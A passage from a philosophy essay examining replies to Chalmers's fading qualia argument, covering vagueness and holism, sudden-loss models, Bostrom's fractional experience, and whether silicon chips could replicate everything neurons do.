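His reply uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. Suppose the surgeons replace the brain in 100 equal blocks, and our use of the word "brain" lets us draw a sharp line in any of 40 places. We may say that the activity stops being brain activity at the 31st replacement, or the 32nd, and so on up to the 70th. A claim is true if it comes out true wherever we draw the line, and indeterminate if it comes out true for some lines but not others. On one version of the theory, its degree of truth is the share of lines that make it true. So after i replacements, with i between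 30 and 70, the claim that the patient has his original experience is true to the degree

(70 − i)/40.

The degree is 1 after 30 replacements, 0.5 after 50, and 0 after 70. Each replacement from the 31st to the 70th lowers it by 0.025.

A degree of 0.5 means that half of the permitted lines imply that Joe sees the same bright red as the original patient, and the other half imply that he experiences nothing. None implies that he sees pink. Nor does any line imply that he is conscious but badly wrong about his experience, because he is right about his experience on every line that implies he has one. Joe therefore does not violate Chalmers's principle that rational, attentive, conscious beings are roughly right about their experience.

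Joe insists that he is definitely conscious, and on this view that isn't definitely true. Mogensen doesn't find this concerning, because anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already accepts that Robot falsely insists on the same thing. Chalmers also based his principle on the cases we know, and none of them is an uncontroversial case of someone who is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

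A functionalist can accept everything about the statue case but compare experience to the statue's likeness to Aristotle rather than to its bronze. When all the bronze has gone, there is still a statue of Aristotle, as good a likeness as ever. If a headache resembles the likeness more than the bronze, it survives the operation. Mogensen does not need to show that a headache is more like the bronze, only that someone who thinks so can describe the whole series without accepting either Joe's massive error or a definite point of loss.

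### What if the surgeons start with vision?

The reply seems to fail if the surgeons first replace all the neurons that carry visual information and leave the others alone. The activity behind the patient's headache and the sounds he hears is still entirely neural. If each part of an experience is a separate piece of brain activity, he definitely has the headache and definitely has no visual experience. But he says he sees the players' uniforms and notices nothing missing. In that case, he is as wrong about his experience as Chalmers's Joe.

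To avoid this, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. He likewise holds that the brain activity encoding the headache is an experience only as part of a brain-wide pattern. The patient has his entire original experience, including what he sees, if the whole pattern counts as brain activity, and none of it otherwise. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether his head hurts, even though every neuron involved in the headache is still in place.

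Mogensen can explain why people blinded by damage to the visual cortex still have headaches. The overall pattern in their brains is neural and carries no visual information. The patient with chips, by contrast, has a pattern made up of both neurons and silicon, and vision contributes to it.

This has a strange consequence. Suppose a man is blind because of brain damage and has a headache. Surgeons install chips that do everything his visual cortex used to do, and the chips make up enough of the active system that it is unclear whether the system is still a brain. Before the surgery he definitely had a headache. Now it is indeterminate whether he does, and he would definitely have it again if someone unplugged the chips. A holist can accept this, but it is hard to believe that restoring a man's sight could make it indeterminate whether he has a headache.

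Many identity theorists could not accept holism. If pain is the activity of particular neurons, as in the C-fibre example, the man's pain does not depend on what his visual cortex is made of. Holism therefore suits identity theorists who equate whole states of consciousness with whole patterns of brain activity, but not those who equate each kind of sensation with activity in its own region.

Mogensen argues that there are good reasons to accept holism, which explains why everything a person experiences at one time seems to belong to a single overall experience. Chalmers himself defended holism in a 2003 article with Tim Bayne, and has since defended it with some caveats. Mogensen's version is weaker than Bayne's. It allows the same pain to continue while the rest of a person's experience changes, just as a sound wave can pass from air into water even though it is only a disturbance in whatever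 it is passing through.

Some philosophers reject holism because they accept a local theory of visual experience such as Lamme's. Mogensen replies that such theories give them a reason to doubt Chalmers's premise that rational, attentive people are roughly right about their experience. Holists can instead use the reply from vagueness.

The second half of this reply is weaker than the first, because local theories suggest that a person can have experiences he does not know about, whereas Joe claims to have experiences that he lacks. Mogensen also mentions Geoffrey Lee, who argued against holism in 2014 without assuming a local theory. Mogensen thinks his own weaker version of holism escapes Lee's objections, but he does not discuss this in depth.

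### Writing in a fainter and fainter hand

Supervaluationists still have to accept the uncomfortable claim that some replacement in the series of 100 ended the patient's vivid experience, although this is not true of any particular replacement. The claim follows because some replacement crosses the line wherever we draw it. Epistemicists, who think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover, must say that the experience vanished at one particular replacement.

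Mogensen therefore also defends sudden loss. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The writing, which is the vehicle that carries the content, gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence at all, it describes socks that are just as bright as before.

An experience might work the same way. As chips replace neurons, the brain activity that represents a jersey as bright red may become a worse and worse example of brain activity while still representing the jersey as bright red. Eventually, one more replacement ends the experience. The jersey never looks pink to the patient, and he describes its appearance correctly for as long as he sees it.

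Chalmers objected that a sudden loss of experience would require a jump in the laws of nature. But a type identity theorist needs no law to connect a headache with a brain process, because on this view they are the same thing. Similarly, if admirers replace a bronze statue bit by bit with another material, the statue stops being a bronze at one of the replacements without any jump in the laws of physics.

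But it is odd for something as important as experience to depend on such an unimportant boundary. Nobody minds whether a smudge on a page still counts as a sentence, or whether a statue with a little gold in it still counts as a bronze, but the patient does care whether his head hurts. If one more chip can end a throbbing headache at once, we expect that chip to do something remarkable, yet it only passes on the same signals as the neuron it replaced.

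### An equation with a cliff in it

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, use mathematics to defend the view that experience could vanish suddenly. Chalmers had considered systems in which a small change has a large effect, and argued that the affected quantity still passes through the values in between. Sebastián and Martínez reply that the state a system settles into is usually what matters, since the system spends most of its time there. That state can change abruptly even when everything that drives it changes smoothly.

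As Mogensen reports, their example uses a measure H of how vivid a person's experience is, which changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

L stands for the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. H stays constant when the right-hand side is zero, which happens if H is 0 or if L + H² − H⁴ = 0. Treating the second condition as a quadratic equation in H² gives the positive value at which H can settle:

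H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2.

H settles at 1 when L is 0, at about 0.89 when L is −0.16, and at about 0.77 when L is −0.24. When L is −0.25, the square root is zero and H settles at about 0.71. If L drops any further, the formula requires the square root of a negative number, so no positive value of H remains constant and H can settle only at 0. The smallest further loss of neurons is therefore enough to end an experience that was still fairly vivid.

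Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. They claim only that we should not assume otherwise. He also points out that H still falls continuously over time, and may fall quickly or slowly. Before H reaches 0, the patient's experience becomes as faint as Joe's, while the patient still calls it vivid. This hardly matters if it lasts a few milliseconds, but if it lasts an hour, Chalmers's problem returns.

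The equation itself gives some reason to worry about a slow decline. Just below L = −0.25, H stays near 0.71 for a while before it collapses. If the final drop in L is a hundred times smaller, H stays there about ten times longer. Replacing one neuron among billions would presumably lower L very slightly.

Experience also fades somewhat before the cliff. If L starts at 2, H starts at about 1.41 and has fallen by half when L reaches −0.25. A patient at that point would still claim to experience everything as vividly as ever. To avoid the conclusion that the patient is badly mistaken, Sebastián and Martínez would have to suppose that ordinary brains are already close to the cliff.

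The jump in Sebastián and Martínez's example is actually in whether a given value of H is stable. Mogensen argues that stability is probably not a quantity, so this jump does not conflict with Chalmers's claim that quantities depend continuously on one another. They also could not say that only stable values of H count as experience, because H measures vividness, and anyone whose experience is vivid to any degree has an experience.

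### Half a headache

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests that Joe has the same experience as the original patient, but less of it. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same state of pain have two pains, not one. Otherwise, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering to the world, and there would be nothing wrong with it.

Bostrom then argues that there can also be a fraction of an experience. For simplicity, he assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Imagine building it from parts that each respond correctly only 99 per cent of the time. The program would usually soon go wrong, since the chance of 1,000 correct responses in a row is only about 1 in 23,000. But suppose that by luck every part responds correctly throughout. Such runs could range from those with perfectly reliable parts, where the computer is running the program,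 to those with parts that respond at random, where the correct responses are only a coincidence. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience stops at some exact level of reliability. He also thinks that no part of the experience could disappear before the others, because every part depends on equally unreliable components. He concludes that the quantity of the whole experience decreases, and that there might be, for example, 0.85 of a mind.

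If the same thing happens to Joe, his headache throbs exactly as it did before the operation, but he has only half as much of it. There is less pain in the sense that one person with a headache involves less pain than two people with the same headache. Joe notices no change in how his head feels because it feels the same as before.

Mogensen replies that the suggestion leaves open what happens at the end. If reducing the quantity of experience never changes its character, then Robot is conscious too. If the character stays the same until the last step and then disappears, the experience vanishes suddenly. Bostrom could answer that very little vanishes at that step, because if a hundred billion neurons contributed equally, the last replacement would remove a hundred-billionth of the original quantity of experience.

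A more serious problem for the suggestion is that Bostrom reduces the quantity of experience by making a computer's parts less reliable, whereas the patient's chips are as reliable as his neurons were. If running the right program is enough for experience, as Bostrom assumes, the chip brain should have a whole headache. An identity theorist therefore needs her own reason to think that the quantity of pain depends on the number of neurons. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for organizational invariance, and allows that the principle may be true for other reasons.

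### Is Robot himself a borderline case?

Mogensen places the indeterminate cases in the middle of the series and agrees that Robot definitely feels nothing. In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau attributes the indeterminacy to our concepts of experience and extends it to a complete silicon double.

People learned the concept of pain when a neural process and a functional state were both present, and Papineau thinks that nothing in our use of the concept determines exactly which material property it refers to. Robot has the functional state but not the neural process, so he is in pain only if the concept refers to the functional state. There is therefore no definite fact about whether he is in pain, and even someone who knew everything about his chips could not settle the question.

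José Luis Bermúdez objected that this is inconsistent with Papineau's own materialism, because if pain is identical to a material property, the word "pain" must refer to some material property. Papineau can answer that the word definitely refers to some material property, although no particular property is definitely the one. Similarly, Mount Everest is definitely a body of rock, but it is indeterminate exactly how much of the surrounding rock belongs to it.

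This view suits an identity theorist who is unsure whether experience requires neurons. It does not help one who insists that a brain made of chips would feel nothing, because she thinks "pain" does refer to the neural process. It also does not fully explain Joe's case, because even if we decide to use "pain" for the neural process alone, we still have to say whether his pain has faded, vanished or become indeterminate.

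### Could it be unclear whether someone is conscious at all?

Chalmers finds borderline cases of consciousness much less plausible than borderline cases of baldness, and many philosophers agree. A review of Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the intuition by comparing consciousness to a light, which is definitely on even when it is dim. Earthworms might be hard to classify only because we do not know whether they have any experience, not because there is no fact to know.

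The comparison may persuade us only because of how we try to imagine a borderline case. If we picture Joe's experience from the inside, we picture either something, such as a pale pink jersey, or nothing. Whatever we picture experiencing is definitely an experience, so we would fail to imagine a borderline case this way even if such cases existed.

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2017) argues that consciousness has no borderline cases. He claims that every borderline case has a description that would let any sufficiently competent speaker see why it is borderline. For example, if you know that a man is 5 feet 10 inches tall, you can see why he is a borderline case of a tall person in some contexts. But if zombies are conceivable, you could know every physical fact about Joe and still conceive of him as definitely having no experience, so those facts do not show that he is a borderline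 case of consciousness. Simon argues that no other description could show this either.

An identity theorist can deny that knowing what a word means is enough to recognize all its borderline cases. A competent speaker in 1700 who learned exactly which atoms made up a murky liquid could not have worked out that it was a borderline case of water, since nobody knew that water was H2O. Identity theorists think that identities between experiences and brain processes are also discovered. If so, we may need to discover them before we can tell which cases of experience are borderline.

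Simon also uses "borderline case" in a special sense. He allows that a word might be indeterminate without being vague, if ordinary speakers could not be expected to detect the indeterminacy. Mogensen's reply seems to need only that there is no definite fact about whether Joe is conscious, not that speakers can tell this from a description of him. So even if Simon's argument succeeds, it may not refute Mogensen's reply.

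If consciousness does have a sharp boundary, materialists have a problem. Simon himself points out that nature is full of gradual variation, and asks how consciousness could be an exception if it is part of nature. Animals with brains evolved from single-celled organisms over billions of years, and Mogensen finds it incredible that one tiny change in this history produced the first conscious creature. If there was no such change and there are no borderline cases, only extreme views remain, such as that everything is conscious or that nothing is. Tye, who had earlier defended borderline cases, came to think that consciousness is sharp and adopted a form of panpsychism, on which even the smallest particles of matter have a basic kind of consciousness.

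Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defends the opposite conclusion, that some creatures are neither determinately conscious nor determinately not. He compares consciousness to baldness and extraversion, which have grey zones, unlike being exactly equal to 4. An identity theorist has a strong reason to agree. If consciousness is a kind of brain activity, and "brain activity" is vague, she should expect consciousness to have a grey zone even if she cannot imagine being in one.

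The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* defends a version of global workspace theory on which phenomenal consciousness is just the availability of certain contents to systems that control thought and action. In such cases, we could choose how closely a creature must resemble us before we call it conscious, but this would be a decision rather than a discovery. The post concludes that this does not matter, because consciousness adds no extra property to the world.

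An identity theorist could say that there is no definite answer to whether a half-silicon brain has experiences, just as there may be none for an earthworm. This is harder to say about Joe, who has such a brain and is holding his head and asking for aspirin. His doctor wants to know whether he is in pain, and the identity theorist would have to tell her that the question has no definite answer.

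## Can a silicon chip do everything a neuron does?

An identity theorist could also reject the assumption, accepted in the replies so far, that chips could do the neurons' work. If chips cannot do everything neurons do, the patient will not go on speaking and acting exactly as before, so nobody need be in Joe's position, with a faint headache but all the behaviour of a throbbing one. Searle doubted that silicon could duplicate the causal powers of neurons, but he did not say which powers it would lack. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have since given detailed reasons for a similar doubt.

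### What a neuron does besides firing

In the simplest picture, a neuron adds up the signals it receives at its synapses, the junctions where other neurons contact it. If the total is large enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that makes it release a chemical transmitter onto other cells. A chip could copy all of this and still leave out much of what the neuron did.

Some neurons also release nitric oxide, a gas whose molecules are small enough to pass through cell membranes, so it can reach cells with which the neuron has no synapse. There it affects how readily synapses change and where the receptors for other transmitters are. Godfrey-Smith points out in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that blood vessels and glial cells also release and take up nitric oxide. Seth borrows the example from Cao in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and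 says that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas at an infeasible number of places.

Dopamine and noradrenaline raise the same difficulty, because they act over large areas of the brain. They are neuromodulators, chemicals that mostly change how a neuron responds to other signals. A neuromodulator binds to a receptor and sets off a chain of chemical changes inside the cell, which can outlast the original signal. Two neurons may therefore receive the same spikes and respond differently because one has recently been exposed to more dopamine.

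Neurons also affect one another through electric fields. An active neuron drives currents through the fluid around it, and when many neurons are active together, the resulting field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of their neighbours. A neuron that was about to fire may fire a little sooner or later. To keep its neighbours firing when they otherwise would have, a chip would have to respond to the field and also contribute to it.

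In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) cites research on astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells that help to regulate synapses. Some results suggest that when astrocytes in slices of hippocampus release the transmitter glutamate, nearby neurons fire together. In fruit flies, astrocytes directly control the startle response and movement towards or away from chemicals. Cao also notes that the working unit may be smaller than a neuron. Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives signals. A single dendrite can produce local spikes and release transmitter with little or no effect on the rest of the cell, so a chip with one output per neuron would miss this activity.

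A neuron also changes as a result of its own activity, strengthening some synapses, weakening others, and growing new ones. Cao suggests counting these internal changes among the neuron's outputs, because they alter how it will respond in future. A chip that didn't change in the same ways might match a neuron perfectly for an hour but respond differently a month later.

Metabolism, the chemistry by which a cell obtains energy and maintains itself, is perhaps the hardest function to copy. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between neurons and astrocytes. According to a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which Seth cites, some spikes protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of reactive oxygen species, harmful by-products of its energy production. A chip doesn't need this protection, but it must still send the spikes because the neuron's neighbours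 have been receiving them. To send them at the right moments, it has to track how the replaced neuron's metabolism would have behaved.

### Would the patient behave differently?

Philosophers who say that a silicon brain might lack experience usually suppose that it does what a brain does but is made of the wrong material. Godfrey-Smith objects that the usual candidates "will not do the same things". In a brain, signalling and metabolism constantly affect each other. A computer has much signalling but no metabolism, so he thinks it can share only the coarser features of a brain's organization.

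Chalmers asks for the brain's organization to be described in enough detail to determine how the patient is disposed to behave. Godfrey-Smith replies that one can also describe behaviour in more or less detail. Two people may both say "bright red" but differ in how quickly they say it, or in how much their answers vary from one occasion to the next. He thinks artificial parts could produce similar but never identical behaviour. As the surgeons install more chips, the patient's inner workings and behaviour both change more and more. His experience may then fade without anything strange happening, as it does when someone falls asleep.

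A small change in one brain cell can affect many other cells. Suppose a neuron fires only if signals from two other cells reach it within a millisecond of each other. Surgeons replace one of those cells with a chip that responds two milliseconds late. The signals no longer arrive close enough together, so the neuron doesn't fire, and the cells that depend on it may not fire either.

But brains tolerate a good deal of variation. Godfrey-Smith himself says that a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus. A functionalist can therefore settle for a chip that stays within the range of responses the neuron might have given. The patient would then behave as he might have anyway, and nobody thinks he would have lost his headache if his neurons had happened to respond that way. Godfrey-Smith answers that this variation is more than noise, because it reflects the cell's recent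 history and provides raw material for learning. If so, the chip has to copy how the responses drift over time, which is harder than staying within a range but still a definite task.

A change in behaviour also does not show that experience has faded. When a man with a headache drinks coffee, his brain chemistry changes and he becomes more talkative, but his head may still hurt. Godfrey-Smith accepts that behaviour does not settle the matter. He regards the behavioural differences as effects of internal differences, and thinks the internal ones matter to experience. To show this, he relies on his own theory, which traces experience to how living things sense their surroundings and act to keep themselves alive. The chips' failure to do everything a neuron does allows for this theory but does not establish it.

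Cao argues from evolution. Philosophers who defend multiple realizability usually choose examples with a single purpose, such as a valve, which only has to open and close. A part of a brain has many purposes, and each one limits what it could be made of. Suppose that for each of six jobs, a tenth of all possible materials would work, and that success at one job has no bearing on success at the others. Only one material in a million could then do all six. The figures are invented and the jobs are surely not independent, but the example illustrates why Putnam's bet on multiple realizability looks less safe for a neuron than for a valve.

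Neither philosopher is defending the identity theory. Godfrey-Smith says his view can be expressed as a kind of functionalism that takes fine-grained functions seriously. Cao says functionalists and identity theorists might agree, for different reasons, about which actual systems have minds, and that her own reasons are functionalist. An identity theorist who borrows their evidence gets the conclusion she wants about silicon, but the evidence does not help her show that a headache is a neural process rather than the intricate function that only neurons seem able to perform.

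Seth's main target is the view that computation is enough for consciousness. He suggests asking whether events at one level of description depend only on earlier events at that level. Let S be the record of all the spikes in a brain up to now, C the full state of its chemistry, and S′ the spikes that come next. The spikes are informationally closed if

P(S′ | S, C) = P(S′ | S),

so that someone who already knew about the spikes could not improve the prediction by learning about the chemistry. Replacing a neuron is an intervention, so the surgeons would need the causal version of this condition, on which interfering with the chemistry makes no further difference to the spikes. If it held, chips that copied only the spiking could preserve the whole pattern. Engineers design computers so that software has this independence from the details of the hardware. Seth thinks that brains may lack it,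 partly or wholly, because evolution had no reason to keep the levels apart.

The function of some silicon circuits also depends on their material. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to design the configurations of computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. So the entanglement of function with material is not unique to living things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner makes a similar point about Seth's article as a whole, arguing that most of the properties it explores might not be unique to living systems.

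Seth uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" for his own view that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of this idea but thinks he is probably wrong to tie it to predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its own inputs. The objection to neuron replacement does not depend on that theory.

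### What have engineers copied so far?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how complicated one neuron's responses are. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the model cell would fire, given the signals at its synapses. A network needed five to eight layers of simple units to do this well. When the researchers removed the model cell's NMDA receptors, whose response to glutamate depends on the cell's voltage, a single hidden layer was enough.

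This is often taken as a sign of how much one neuron does. But the network's success also counts against the suggestion that no computer could reproduce a neuron's function. The network reproduced only the electrical function of a simulated cell, the step from synaptic signals to voltage and spikes. The test left out nitric oxide, new synapses and the cell's energy supply.

Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, recorded from rat neurons in the hippocampus and in the part of the brainstem that controls breathing. They used the recordings to tune analogue silicon circuits whose parts imitate ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. When they injected the same currents into cells and circuits, the voltages changed in nearly the same way, but the circuits did not release transmitters, grow or take in nutrients.

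Each circuit used about 140 nanowatts. Eighty-six billion of them, about one for each neuron in a human brain, would use about 12,000 watts, whereas a brain uses about 20. The heat from that much electronics in the skull would kill the patient. According to a news report, *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* (Santora, 2020), the chip is a quarter the size of a postage stamp. Another team's artificial neuron from 2015, made from a conductive organic chemical, was too large to implant in a brain and oversimplified its signals.

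Two devices from 2025 come closer to real neurons. Fu, Gao and colleagues built one that fires at about a tenth of a volt, as a neuron does, and matches a neuron in the energy and timing of its spikes (*Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values*). They also connected it to living heart cells and added chemical sensors that changed its firing. Zhao and colleagues used the movement of silver ions to imitate the way a neuron builds up charge, fires and pauses before it can fire again (*A spiking artificial neuron based on one diffusive memristor, one transistor and one resistor*). Their device also varies a little from one occasion to the next, and how easily it fires changes with use.

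These two devices copy more of a neuron than earlier ones did, including a little of its chemistry and adaptability. Neither releases nitric oxide, sprouts new branches, or exchanges chemicals with glial cells. They are also less like ordinary computer chips than earlier devices were. The first relies on protein nanowires from bacteria, and the second on ions that move as they do in a cell. Copying a neuron more fully may therefore mean using materials that behave more like one.

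### Hard to build or contrary to the laws of nature?

The heat of 86 billion circuits is an engineering problem, because better circuits might use less power and no law of nature forbids them. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* (2022) argues from unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information that minds depend more on their material than functionalists suppose. But even if a silicon brain needed its own power station, its inefficiency would not show that the patient felt nothing.

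Chalmers draws the same distinction, granting that replacing neurons might be technologically impossible but seeing no reason to think the laws of nature rule it out. He points out that we already have artificial arms and legs, and sees no reason in principle why an artificial neuron should be different. But an artificial leg can be good enough for walking without doing everything a leg does, such as making blood cells in the marrow of the thigh bone. Chalmers's argument requires the chips to reproduce every influence a neuron has that makes a difference to the rest of the brain.

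Physical limits rule out some replacements. Chalmers allowed that a chip might look up each response in a stored table. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses, each either active or silent in a given millisecond. The table then needs an entry for each of 2^10,000 combinations, or about 10^3,010. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store such a table. A chip that calculated its responses would avoid this problem, but Cao points out that calculation has limits too. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power. If a chip had to simulate all of a neuron's molecules and keep up with the living cells around it, perhaps no computer of a permissible size would be fast enough.

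A functionalist will answer that the chip has to reproduce only the molecules' effects on the rest of the brain, which may take far less work. Beniaguev and colleagues' network did not simulate any molecules. Whether a similar approach would work for a neuron's chemical effects is an open question.

Cao uses the example of a green brain to show how something we can describe can still be physically impossible. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but plausibly no set of materials that looks green could also do everything the brain's materials do. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green brain that works exactly like ours, even though no law is specifically about green brains. They might rule out a silicon duplicate in the same indirect way, if no combination of parts can do every job at once.

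Researchers disagree about how strong a conclusion this supports. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, are convinced that the laws of nature do not permit a chip that preserves all of a neuron's relevant functions. They say that preserving them all would probably take another biological neuron. Seth, more cautiously, says that such arguments "do not disprove" the possibility of a silicon replacement, though they challenge the assumption that there must be one. Godfrey-Smith sets aside questions about what the laws of nature permit, as hard to address directly, and asks how hard it would be for things to be different.

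Seth's caution fits the evidence better. Nobody knows how to build a chip that performs every function on his long list, but nobody has shown that such a chip would break a law of nature. Seth fairly objects to readers who say "let's just imagine we can". If there are good reasons to think that something cannot happen under our laws of nature, we learn little about what those laws permit by imagining that it does. Chalmers's conclusion is about those laws, so he cannot treat whether such a chip is possible as a technicality.

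### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers can keep his principle of organizational invariance even if silicon cannot duplicate what neurons do, because it applies only to functional isomorphs. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle, because she asks only whether different materials could share the brain's organization.

He can also accommodate any item on the list. He already allows for replacing glial cells, and he could treat the level of nitric oxide at each point in the brain as another component. A silicon system with no equivalent for it would then not be an isomorph. But each addition makes the principle apply to fewer systems, and if the list grew long enough, only living brains might qualify. This raises the question of how finely to define function.

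Joe, who is partway between the original patient and Robot, is in some ways harder to build than Robot. A brain made entirely of chips could pass digital messages in place of nitric oxide, but Joe's chips have to exchange the gas with the living cells next to them. The silicon circuit in the dancing qualia argument has the same problem. Robot might therefore be possible even if nobody could build him by replacing one neuron at a time. An identity theorist could then accept that Robot could exist and still deny that anyone like Joe could.

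Chalmers considered a version of this objection in which the chips are too big to fit. He replied that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those pairs. This reply is weaker than it looks against an identity theorist, who can say that the principle holds only for pairs made of the same kind of living tissue. She would also have to claim that it is no coincidence that those pairs are the ones that allow gradual replacement.

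A better example for Chalmers would use living cells. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids. Pober and Schwitzgebel report a search that found thousands of other sets that would be about as good in certain respects. Suppose bioengineers grew neurons from one of these sets, and surgeons replaced a patient's neurons with them one by one. The new cells would fire, release nitric oxide, take up dopamine, burn sugar and form new synapses just as the old ones did. Nobody has made such cells, but most of Godfrey-Smith's and Cao's objections to silicon would not apply to them, because they would have a metabolism and do the same jobs in much the same way. Godfrey-Smith says he is not claiming that particular chemical elements or molecules must matter.

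If the identity theorist counts the new cells as neurons of the same kind, the patient still has his headache and she has no disagreement with Chalmers about this case. If she identifies the headache with a process in our own proteins, she has to say that it fades or vanishes as the new cells go in, or that at some stage there is no fact about whether he has it. She has to say this even though the patient complains as he always did, and she can no longer object that the replacements do not work.

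Pober and Schwitzgebel estimate, very conservatively, that at least a thousand species with roughly human abilities to plan, communicate and cooperate have arisen or will arise in the observable universe. Many of these species probably have a different chemistry from ours, and Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that it would be suspiciously lucky if we were conscious and none of them were. They agree that the neuron replacement argument fails, but say that its failure bears only on minds like ours. A creature that is not a duplicate of a human being might still have experiences, perhaps very unlike human ones.

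A type identity theorist can accept this unless she also claims that all experience is neural. If she does, she has to say that these clever and cooperative aliens feel nothing unless they have neurons, and the limits of silicon chips don't support that claim. The authors disagree about silicon. Pober would assume that present computer chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel thinks that excluding silicon is hard to justify once other materials are admitted.

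## Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

An argument begs the question if nobody would accept one of its premises without already accepting its conclusion. Searle accused Chalmers of this in 1997, and later critics have made the accusation more specific. Some say that Chalmers assumes his conclusion when he calls the chips functionally identical to neurons, and others say that he does so when he expects readers to trust Joe's judgement about his own experience.

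### What does "functionally identical" mean?

Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a patient's visual cortex. The neuron took in signals at its synapses and released a transmitter in response. In between, ions flowed through its membrane and changed its voltage. It also burned sugar, made proteins and slightly warmed the fluid around it. The replacement chip calculates the right response to each set of signals and releases the same transmitter at the same moment, but it has no membrane for ions to flow through.

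If "functionally identical" means giving the same outputs for the same inputs, the chip is functionally identical to the neuron it replaces. But an identity theorist may think that seeing red partly consists in the flow of ions inside neurons like that one. If so, the chip leaves out part of the experience even though its outputs match the neuron's. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's December 2022 blog post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, made the same complaint about everything that goes on inside a neuron.

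If "functionally identical" instead means doing everything the neuron does, the chip doesn't qualify. It would need a membrane, a supply of sugar and the machinery for making proteins, which would make it very like a neuron. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance would then apply only to brains made of neurons or near copies of them, so an identity theorist could accept the principle without conceding anything about silicon.

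Chalmers uses a third meaning, on which an influence is part of the functional organization only if it helps determine how the whole system is disposed to behave. We can apply this to the chip by changing one feature of the neuron at a time and asking whether any of the patient's dispositions would change. The chip has to get the timing right if releasing the transmitter a few milliseconds late would change them, but it need not give off the same heat if a slightly cooler cell would make no difference. The flow of ions affects the rest of the brain only through what the cell sends out and how the cell itself changes, so the chip can produce those effects by other means. It may also have to copy the nitric oxide and the slow changes in synapses that make neurons so hard to replace. Whether silicon can do all this is a factual question that no definition settles.

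Chalmers starts by supposing that Robot has the same organization as a conscious human but no experience, so he does not beg the question by going straight from "same organization" to "same experience". He grants, for the sake of argument, that experience might depend on something inside the neurons. An identity theorist who points out that the chip has no flow of ions only adds detail to that supposition. Chalmers then argues that the supposition leads to Joe, who is conscious and rational but hopelessly wrong about what he is experiencing, and the identity theorist still has to say what she thinks about Joe.

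Chalmers's way of choosing the level of detail has a gap, because several levels may be detailed enough to determine behaviour. He says himself that a level coarser than single neurons might do. At the coarsest level, we could treat the whole brain as one component with an enormous number of states and a rule for what follows each of them. That rule would determine the patient's behaviour completely, yet a machine that worked quite differently inside could also follow it. Even Block's machine, which stores a response to every series of inputs, might do so.

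Chalmers allows that such a machine could behave like him without judging as he does. So he must specify the brain's organization in enough detail to preserve the processes behind judgement as well as behaviour. This requirement makes little difference to Joe's case, because the surgeons preserve the organization of his brain neuron by neuron.

The first charge therefore has very little force against the definition. It has more force against Chalmers's description of Joe as free of any "functional pathology", which Block thinks already assumes functionalism. The question there is whether Joe's introspection works, which a definition of functional identity cannot settle.

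### Why should anyone believe Joe?

Schwitzgebel argued in a 2022 post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, that the argument has an "audience problem", and he developed the objection in a second post with the same title in October 2024. Chalmers is trying to persuade people who suspect that silicon is the wrong material for experience. They do not believe Robot when he says that he sees bright red. If they did, they would not need the argument. But Chalmers expects them to find it incredible that Joe could be wrong when he says exactly the same thing. Schwitzgebel asks why they should trust Joe if they do not trust Robot.

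Suppose there are 100 steps from the original patient, at stage 0, to Robot, at stage 100. A doubtful reader trusts the patient's report at stage 0 and distrusts Robot's. It would be odd for her to trust the report at stage 99, when the patient is almost the same as Robot. Schwitzgebel then considers two nearby stages closer to the middle, say 55 and 60. Suppose the reader can assume that if Robot feels nothing, the patient at stage 60 feels nothing either, but she cannot assume this about stage 55. She should then doubt the report at stage 60, and it is unclear why she should be confident about the report at stage 55, since nearly the same mechanism produces it. She could extend her trust forwards from the original patient or her distrust backwards from Robot, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer extending the trust.

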